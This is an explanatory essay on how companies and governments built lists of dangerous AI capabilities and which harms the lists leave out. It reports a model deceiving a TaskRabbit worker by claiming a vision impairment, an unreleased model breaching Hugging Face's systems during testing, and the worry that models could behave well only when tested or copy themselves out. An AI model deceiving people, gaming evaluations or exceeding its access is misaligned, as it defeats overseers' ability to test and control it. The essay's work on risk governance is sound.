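# How lists of dangerous AI capabilities were built and what they leave out

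## What a dangerous-capability list is and what it decides

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, either because a person misuses the model or because the model acts against its developers' intentions. The standard example is coaching an amateur through producing a lethal pathogen. Another example is breaking into a power company's network without human guidance. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published short lists of such capabilities, and governments have written lists too.

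A capability list is the set of dangerous capabilities or risk areas that a document names for testing and safeguards. Most lists include cyberattacks, some form of autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Autonomy overlaps with loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

When a company puts a capability on its list, it promises to look for that capability in its major new models, and to add protections or hold a model back if it finds it. The company makes no such promise about harms outside the list, which may be just as real and may reach more people.

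### Capability, threat model, risk and harm

Suppose a model can guide someone with a college education and no laboratory experience through growing a known pathogen, answering questions and using photographs of a failed culture to work out what went wrong. That is a capability, a fact about the model that testers can look for without anyone coming to harm.

A threat model describes how a capability could lead to harm, either through an actor or through the model itself. In this example, a small terrorist cell has money and a motive but no microbiologist. Its members buy equipment, grow the pathogen with the model's help and release it in a city. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the ideas behind company policies of this kind, explains the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very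 few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with the motive.

The risk combines the chance that somebody completes that path with the damage that would follow. Much of it depends on facts outside the model. Karnofsky notes that if suppliers screened every order for synthetic DNA, the weapon might stay out of reach even for a group with expert advice. The risk would then be far smaller, even though the model would be just as capable. This is why the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest developers, calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

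Companies usually care about marginal risk, or uplift, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Marginal risk depends heavily on which tools count as existing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a novice with the tools of 2021 as its baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Meta also counts other companies' advanced models. A known weakness of such a moving baseline is what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little to what is already available and the total risk grows, though no single addition looks alarming.

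The harm is what happens to people at the end of the path, which in the example is illness and death. Company lists cover only harm above some level of severity, and the level varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The company keeps this separate document to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

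The lists often mix these categories. "Cybersecurity" is a field of capability, while "loss of control" is closer to an outcome. The difference matters because a test run before release can measure only the capability, and the steps from there to an outcome have to be inferred.

### The if-then rule

A dangerous-capability list creates obligations only through a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

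Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, the company will delay release or development until protections Y are in place. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper works through one such promise in detail. It starts with a tripwire, which companies call a capability threshold and which is the level of a listed capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the paper's example, the user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model reaches the threshold if its advice gives that user a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

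The company then needs a way to find out. The ideal experiment would give one group of such people the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then ask both to build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common ones. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for the particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation is closest to the ideal experiment. Novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates.

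Cheap tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that answers biology questions worse than an unaided person is unlikely to replace a biologist, but a high score doesn't show that anyone could use the model's answers to make a weapon. Companies therefore allow for error. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

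Crossing the threshold triggers the "then" half of the rule, which requires safeguards. Some keep users from getting dangerous help, through training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and restricting access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the refusals. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards ready before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them in place while it is still in development. OpenAI's 2025 text requires it to stop development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

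In August 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that upper threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. The company paused some of its work, including two weeks of training, and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rule can therefore stop work, but OpenAI writes it, interprets the tests and can change the text. Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework just as its models were reaching the thresholds in it.

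The promise is also not equally firm everywhere. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

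### What listing changes: two imagined harms

A hypothetical company with a framework like OpenAI's is a few weeks from releasing a new model. One employee worries that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, a capability on the company's list. Another has noticed that the model gives confident, wrong answers about housing law, and fears that thousands of tenants will miss the deadline for contesting an eviction. The list doesn't cover this second harm. Both harms are also invented, but the treatment of the weapons case follows OpenAI's published procedure.

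Specialists already maintain a written threat model for weapons, and a committee of senior employees (at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group) has approved it. No team is assigned to concerns about evictions, so they go to whoever will take them, perhaps the product team or a lawyer.

Before the model is released, the weapons specialists have to test it. They use a version that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do, and their questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the weapon's release. The results go to the committee in a Capabilities Report. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or order a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. For housing law, by contrast, a conscientious product team may write its own test and learn that one answer in twelve gives a wrong date, but no one has decided in advance whether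 that is too many.

If the model crosses the High threshold for biological weapons, the company must also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could still happen, what protections are in place and how well each one works. The committee makes a recommendation, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. If the safeguards fall short, the framework rules out the release. By contrast, the manager in charge of the launch can settle the housing problem in an afternoon, and could add a disclaimer and ship on schedule without breaking any commitment in the framework.

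Afterwards the company publishes the scope of its weapons testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with some redactions, and outsiders can dispute them. It may also publish something about legal advice, but if it doesn't, readers won't know that anything is missing.

The tenants still have some protection. The product team may retrain the model after complaints arrive, the usage policy may forbid certain kinds of legal work, and tenants or a consumer regulator may go to court. Real companies rely on the same arrangements. Anthropic addresses concerns outside its catastrophic-risk policy through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers keep broader risk policies alongside their frameworks.

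Karnofsky gives a reasonable argument for dividing the work this way in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He writes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes that someone can prevent, while harms that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and noticing and reacting to them may work better. The missed evictions fit the second description well. But this approach requires somebody to watch for the pattern, and the first few hundred tenants will lose their homes before anyone reacts.

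### Three ways a risk can be missing

A harm can take a list's authors by surprise for quite different reasons.

Sometimes nobody foresaw the risk. Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper warned that risks no one had yet thought of might turn out to matter more than those receiving attention. It is hard to prove afterwards that nobody foresaw a danger, even if documents from the time never mention it, because someone may have thought of it and left it out of the published text.

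In other cases people foresaw the risk but chose to leave it off the list. OpenAI once tracked persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do. In April 2025 it decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria and left it to usage rules, monitoring and public policy. Such decisions leave a written record, so outsiders can examine the criteria and dispute them.

A listed risk can also arise in a situation that the safeguards don't cover. Axios reported that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. Cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list. At the High level, however, OpenAI's 2025 framework tied its safeguards against misuse to release outside the company, and its safeguards against a misbehaving model to large-scale use inside it. A test run is arguably neither, so the gap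 was in where and when the safeguards applied rather than in what the list included.

Severity is the natural explanation for why some risks reach the lists and others do not, and it is a large part of the explanation companies give. Selection pressures may also play a part. These are features of a risk, or of the process for listing it, that make listing more or less likely regardless of how much harm the risk would do. Three hypotheses about these pressures are worth testing against the record. The measurability hypothesis is that list authors favour risks for which someone can build a test with a usable score. The precedent hypothesis is that they favour risks that resemble dangers which laws, agencies and specialists already handle. The salience hypothesis is that they favour risks that are vivid and that they discuss often.

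## The nine capabilities of May 2023 and the broader lists before them

In May 2023, 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes published a table of nine dangerous capabilities, several of which recur in most company lists today. Longer lists of AI harms already existed, and some of the people who wrote them also worked on the table, so comparing the two can show which harms they knew about but left out. This section traces three harms through the older lists because each later became a public concern: people trusting models too much, people growing emotionally attached to chatbots, and damage to jobs and incomes.

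### Three earlier lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, 2018) contains the oldest list, which sorts threats from attackers into three domains. Digital security covers automated hacking and phishing emails tailored to each victim. Physical security covers attacks with drones, robots and driverless cars. Political security covers surveillance of dissidents, targeted propaganda and fabricated video of politicians. The paper considers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and only deliberate attempts to undermine someone else's security.

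That last condition excluded mass unemployment, a race between developers who cut corners on safety, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. Brundage and colleagues called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them to others. They explained that earlier work had paid more attention to unintended harms, such as algorithmic bias, than to deliberate ones. Their report does discuss misplaced trust, but as a weakness an attacker could exploit. For instance, a convincing chatbot might win a victim's confidence over a long conversation.

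Three years later a group mostly at DeepMind took up the harms of ordinary use. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation, including bad medical or legal advice
- malicious uses, such as scams, disinformation and malicious code
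- harms from human-computer interaction, which come from talking to a system that seems human
- automation, access and environmental harms

They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and listed code for cyberattacks and weapons as anticipated. They finished the work in summer 2021 and left out anything that depended on capabilities several years away, which excluded most of what people now call loss of control. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published sources, later used the scheme's six areas as its starting framework, partly because the work was among the most cited in its field.

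OpenAI released the third list with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the safeguards around it. The company names twelve risk areas there:

- hallucinations, meaning invented facts
- harmful content
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, meaning bias and unequal treatment
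- disinformation and influence operations
- proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, such as seeking power
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration, meaning a race between developers that lowers safety standards
- overreliance

Weapons and lost jobs therefore sat side by side on one company's list two months before the nine capabilities appeared.

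OpenAI arrived at these areas by recruiting more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. It chose their fields partly from risks people had already observed and partly from what users were interested in. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company conceded that its method probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This admission directly supports the salience hypothesis. But the same method also produced entries for economic impacts and overreliance, so salience among experts does not by itself narrow a list to weapons and hacking.

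### Reliance, attachment and jobs in the earlier lists

The earlier lists covered overreliance well. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who talk to a human-like system may credit it with empathy or sound reasoning it doesn't have, even when they know it is a machine, and may then follow its advice without checking it. OpenAI defined overreliance as excessive trust and dependence, and expected it to grow as models improved, because the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot. It also expected some users to lose skills they no longer practised. It suggested that a model's hedging could increase overreliance too, if users took the caution as a sign that they could trust the rest of what it said.

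Emotional attachment is harder to find. It is not one of the 21 risks in the 2021 paper, although the paper mentions most of the related ideas. The closest example is an invented exchange in which an anxious, sad user wants therapy or a friend, and the system claims to be a qualified therapist. The concern there is poor care and disappointment, not the bond itself. Elsewhere Weidinger and colleagues mention companionship agents as a possible product. They also warn that what people confide to a chatbot could help somebody build an addictive application, citing video recommendation systems that had induced excessive use.

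OpenAI went about as far in 2023, when it urged developers to prevent dependency by not implying that the model is human and by considering how changes in its tone or "perceived personality" might affect users. This advice appeared in the entry on overreliance, which was mainly about people failing to catch errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), written for a later model, did list anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance among the areas that needed more study.

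Both of the later lists had separate entries for economic effects. Weidinger and colleagues considered widespread unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that automation would create a few well-paid jobs in research and technology and many poorly paid ones, such as checking a model's output for mistakes. They also thought that models might undercut writers and artists by producing close substitutes for their work without infringing copyright. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even occupations that require years of education, such as legal services, and noted that earlier waves of automation had increased inequality.

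By the spring of 2023, published lists had named two of the three harms, reliance and jobs, and researchers had partly described the other. The people who wrote the May 2023 table could hardly have missed this, so leaving out reliance and jobs, at least, was a choice. Five of them (Shahar Avin, Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Sebastian Farquhar and Ben Garfinkel) had worked on the 2018 report. Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins had worked on the 2021 paper, and OpenAI credits Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo for work on the GPT-4 system card.

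### The nine capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) says developers should test their models for the ability to cause extreme harm and for any tendency to do so. It calls tests of ability "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests of tendency "alignment evaluations". The table lists what to look for in tests of ability.

| Capability | What the model could do |
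|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit security flaws, avoid detection inside a network, or slip subtle bugs into code it helps to write |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict how a person will react to a lie, and impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change what people believe, and talk them into things they would not otherwise do |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence where many actors are involved |
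| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks, or make the people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Recognise that it is a model, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in public use |
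| Self-proliferation | Break out of its computing environment, copy out its own code and weights, and earn money to rent more computers |

Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, and all three companies now have their own capability lists. The others came from the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 before its release, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Collective Intelligence Project, Mila (an AI institute in Quebec) and the universities of Cambridge, Montréal, Oxford and Toronto. Before publishing, they discussed the subject at an online session and a one-day workshop in February 2023.

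Shevlane and colleagues defined "extreme" in rough numbers as tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. That death toll is higher than the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The 2023 definition also covers severe disruption of the social and political order, which it doesn't quantify. Its examples are a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of "publics, governments, and other human-led organisations".

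Most of the nine capabilities are on the list because they are useful for attack, either to gain influence over people or to threaten their security. Others, such as situational awareness, would help a model that was working against its developers to escape their oversight. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. The list leaves out skills that are useful for almost everything, such as understanding text or browsing the internet, although an attacker would need those too. The paper points out that causing harm on this scale is difficult, and that even determined terrorist groups with plenty of resources often fail. The list is an attempt to name the abilities that might allow such efforts to succeed.

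"Model evaluation for extreme risks" says that the worst cases are likely to combine several capabilities, and that a model can get a missing one from its user or from hired workers. The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4, which OpenAI describes in the system card, shows how this might work. The model asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The testers still found the model ineffective at self-proliferation, which means copying itself and acquiring resources on its own.

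The nine capabilities were not limited to those that someone could already measure, but each had to be a danger that examining a model could, at least in principle, reveal. In May 2023, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" cited early work on four of them. The Alignment Research Center was testing self-proliferation. OpenAI and its outside testers had tried GPT-4 on hacking tasks and on buying chemicals, which bears on weapons. Google DeepMind was building a game called "Make-me-say" to measure manipulation, in which a model must steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. For political strategy, the paper offered only a suggestion that a model might score well in forecasting competitions on world affairs. It described alignment evaluations as likely to be the hardest to build, but still called for them.

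### Two exclusions

Shevlane and colleagues explicitly exclude structural risks, meaning harms that depend mainly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces rather than on a single misuse or malfunction. They say model evaluation "sheds less light on these risks" because so much depends on things outside the model. They also exclude harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, arguing that developers' existing tests of accuracy and robustness are best suited to such failures.

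There were good reasons to draw the boundary there. Existing tests measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the copying of protected text, but very few covered extreme dangers. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" cites a 2022 survey in which 36 percent of responding AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Developers also need evidence they can collect before deciding whether to release a particular model. The draft EU AI Act concentrated on risky applications, but a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even when it is used in a harmless product such as a recipe assistant.

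"Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls its table "non-exhaustive" and describes the risks it excludes as important. It also warns against placing too much faith in test results, and says developers should keep monitoring a model after release and design new tests based on what they see. Because the paper is about evaluations, it is reasonable for it to focus on risks that evaluations can test for. That focus becomes a problem if a company treats the table as its list of the most important AI risks.

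As a result, the size of a harm no longer decides whether it counts. A serious decline in public discourse meets the paper's own definition of extreme, and it is in scope if a propagandist causes it with a highly persuasive model. But the same decline is considered structural, and therefore out of scope, if it happens because millions of people use ordinary models for ordinary writing. The same goes for hundreds of billions of dollars in lost wages. There was less evidence in 2023 than there is now about how likely such harms are, but the stated reason for excluding them doesn't depend on their likelihood.

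The boundary is also less sharp than it looks, because weapons risks depend on outside facts too, such as how suppliers screen orders. During the GPT-4 tests, a tester connected the model to chemistry tools and then tried to buy one of the compounds it proposed. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, yet the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or someone had mishandled the package. No test of GPT-4 could have shown how easily a stranger could get the same delivery, but nobody concluded that weapons should come off the list. Shevlane and colleagues accept that the difference is one of degree. They write that structural risks depend "especially" heavily on outside forces, and they list factors beyond the AI system first among their method's limitations.

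A better defence of the exclusion, not spelled out in the paper, is that a weapons plot needs particular help from the model, which a developer can test for and block. Job losses require only a model that is good at people's work. Customers pay for that ability, so a threshold for it would limit the product. This explains why economic harm fits badly into a table of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show that the harm is small or that a developer can do nothing about it.

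The case for excluding incompetence is weaker, at least for overreliance. Accuracy tests count a model's mistakes, but the harm depends on how many of those mistakes people catch. Weidinger and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it more. Suppose users of the less accurate model check every answer and catch every error, while users of the more accurate one check nothing. Over a million answers from each model, the less accurate one does no harm, while 10,000 mistakes from the more accurate one go unnoticed. Measuring this problem would require studying users as well as testing the model, so the claim that existing tests covered it was not quite true.

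Emotional attachment fits neither exclusion. A chatbot that people grow attached to may be performing very well, so incompetence doesn't describe the problem, and the harm can occur between one person and one product without larger social forces. The nearest of the nine capabilities is persuasion and manipulation, but a user can become attached without anybody trying to manipulate them. Attachment may have been left out simply because it didn't seem severe enough, since few people in 2023 would have predicted that attachment to chatbots would cause tens of thousands of deaths. Its absence from the table is therefore weak evidence about whether it can be measured.

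Methods other than model testing were already in use for structural risks. To find out whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how different launch plans would change concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that a further six-month delay would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI also studied how the release might affect international stability, and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI called its forecasting approach experimental, and a forecast is weaker evidence than a laboratory result. Still, the forecasts addressed a structural risk before release, and they concerned the launch, which OpenAI controlled.

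Five months after the table appeared, another Google DeepMind team called capability testing "critical, but insufficient" in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). The team proposed adding two layers of testing, one for how people interact with a system and one for the system's effects on society. Two team members, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, had also worked on the nine capabilities.

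Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their example. A capability test can show how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether people believe the errors depends on who is using the model, for what, and how clearly the product labels its output, so finding out requires studying users. Measuring the effect on public trust requires evidence about society at large, because that effect depends on things like fact-checkers and media norms. The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers once tested each component of a hazardous process separately and added up the results, but this approach fails in systems where software and people interact freely.

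The wider approach would have brought overreliance and economic effects back into scope, but it is harder to tie to a release decision. A developer can run a hacking test in the weeks before a launch, but much of the evidence about trust, habits or wages appears only after many people have used the system for some time, which is too late for an if-then commitment tied to release.

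## American and British government lists built on weapons categories

In July 2023, two months after Shevlane and colleagues published their list of nine dangerous capabilities, the White House persuaded seven AI companies to test their models for a list of dangers. A presidential order followed in October and a British summit in November. The officials behind these efforts could draw on decades of policy on weapons, terrorism and computer crime, and on agencies that already employed specialists in those fields.

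### What the companies promised in July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the promises, which were voluntary. The main one was red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what it will do. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as help with making or acquiring weapons
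- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- the ability of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The companies probably contributed self-copying and tool use, which were not familiar to security officials the way weapons and hacking were. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement for the British summit that outside testing of GPT-4 had already covered both, along with CBRN weapons and cyber risk. The signatories were therefore largely promising to test for capabilities that at least one of them had already tested for.

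Bias was the exception, and it also appeared in separate promises on research and public reporting. Even so, the fact sheet that officials released with the commitments, quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of "the most significant sources of AI risks" and listed broader societal effects after them.

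Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The promises that mentioned particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover GPT-4.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers fraud, discrimination, lost jobs, privacy and competition as well as weapons. But its new duty to report on AI models applied to only one class of them, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy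 or public health. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The weapons and cyber examples have a long history in security policy. "Dual-use" is an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. CBRN is a standard heading in defence and counter-terrorism planning. The order's cyber provisions relied on a national emergency over malicious hacking declared in 2015. Its reporting duty used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

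Evasion of human control, which resembles the deception and self-proliferation entries in the nine capabilities, reached an official list without a weapons precedent. Precedent seems to have mattered more for what agencies had to do about each risk. The order gave CBRN threats their own section, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. The Pentagon had to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, and federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. There were no comparable measures for a model that evades its overseers, because no department was responsible for that risk.

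The reporting requirement for companies also had gaps. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list left out chemical and nuclear weapons, and companies that had done no red-teaming on the four listed subjects had no results to report.

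The order temporarily used the amount of computation in training to decide which models counted. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times less, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this confused the danger with a convenient way of counting it, because the order was concerned with effects but was triggered by inputs. The paper points to small targeting models that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, which would have fallen far below either threshold. The criticism is a little unfair to the drafters, who named dangerous tasks in the definition and clearly knew that small biological models could matter. But it is right about the temporary rule, which would have missed a small, specialised weapon.

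### Why biological weapons stood out in 2023

Congress responded to COVID-19, which had recently killed millions of people, by creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The White House launched it on July 21, 2023, the same day it announced the companies' commitments. In October the executive order named the office's director among the officials who would receive the National Academies study. The pandemic had shown how much damage a pathogen can do, but it was not evidence that a chatbot could help anyone make one.

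In June 2023 researchers at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about possible pandemic agents and got relevant answers. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine. In July a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, cited a system built on GPT-4 that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments, some involving chemical weapons. That result concerned automation in chemistry, not biology.

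In its own testing of GPT-4, OpenAI did compare the model with ordinary search engines. Testers asked both the same questions, about information that was public but hard to find, and GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire such a weapon.

The most prominent warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25. Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that current models could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, models would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years. Most of the evidence behind this forecast was confidential.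 The White House had published the commitments four days before he testified, so his testimony could not have been the reason biology was on that list, although Anthropic was one of the seven signatories. The testimony could have influenced the October order.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the November summit, reports that experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk. It adds that whether models offered anything beyond web search remained unclear, because studies did "not yet control for this". The evidence in 2023 justified testing whether models could help with biological weapons, but it could not show that such help was already dangerous.

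Controlled studies came later, and their results depend on what people were asked to do. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people using its Claude Opus 4 model wrote markedly better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without them.

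*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that stand in for producing a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 percent of the group without AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

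So far Amodei's forecast has held up better for planning than for laboratory work. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and AI companies have released much stronger ones since, so it gives little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

### The Bletchley summit and what it left to others

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to two categories: misuse, for instance in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left out misinformation, bias and "the potential for mass automation" because it thought existing international and national processes could best address them. It wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and others.

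This is nearly the reverse of the precedent hypothesis. Officials' reason for leaving out certain risks was that institutions already handled them, but institutions also handled biological weapons and hacking. A treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, and Britain has a National Cyber Security Centre. The reason holds only in the narrower sense that other forums had begun to discuss how AI affects fairness and jobs, while none was dealing with what the most advanced models might do for an attacker. That is a fair way to plan a two-day meeting for about 100 people. It doesn't show which harm is worse, and the government stated that it did not mean to minimise the risks it left out.

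Some people objected to the focus at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had called "frontier model" a moving target that exempted existing models from attention. The excluded subjects still came up at the summit, where one session described the societal risks of advanced AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). But a UK Parliament statement after the summit reported that attendees found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

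The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the resulting declaration, which followed the same order. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories are "especially concerned" about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and in areas where advanced AI may amplify disinformation. A paragraph earlier, they describe fairness, privacy and bias as critically important matters that existing forums should examine.

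The government's background papers were broader than its agenda. The discussion paper has full sections on labour markets, bias and the spread of unreliable information, and it warns that models might nudge vulnerable users towards harmful actions. It also mentions a companion chatbot that quickly built trust and intimacy with people, one of whom said they were "happily retired from human relationships". The paper presents this as an early sign that AI could manipulate people and so escape human control, and does not consider whether the attachment itself might harm the user.

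The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* says that an annex drew on intelligence assessments. The annex's main finding, as summarised in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023), was that digital risks such as fraud, scams, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse images were the most likely to occur by 2025 and would have the highest impact. Of these, only cyberattacks featured in the summit's headline categories. This is partly because the summit focused on risks further ahead than 2025, but officials had a near-term severity ranking and did not build the agenda on it.

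The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) shows why measurable dangers had an advantage. It suggested that companies tie each risk threshold to "specific, testable observations", so that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Its example was a model that raises the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The paper warned that no fixed set of tests was likely to catch every risk reliably, and recommended forecasts and exploratory work as well.

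### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The AI Safety Institute, which Britain set up that November to test advanced models, started with a wider remit than the summit's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that help attackers, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and societal impacts. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and trust in institutions. Some of that work could use data from models already in public use and so avoid the limits of testing before release.

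The AI Safety Institute explained that it began with risks that were significant and plausible, and where it had the skills in-house or could find a partner who did. The available expertise therefore influenced which risks it tested first, as well as their seriousness. For example, a government with a large biodefence laboratory can start testing for biological risks sooner than it can start studying loneliness.

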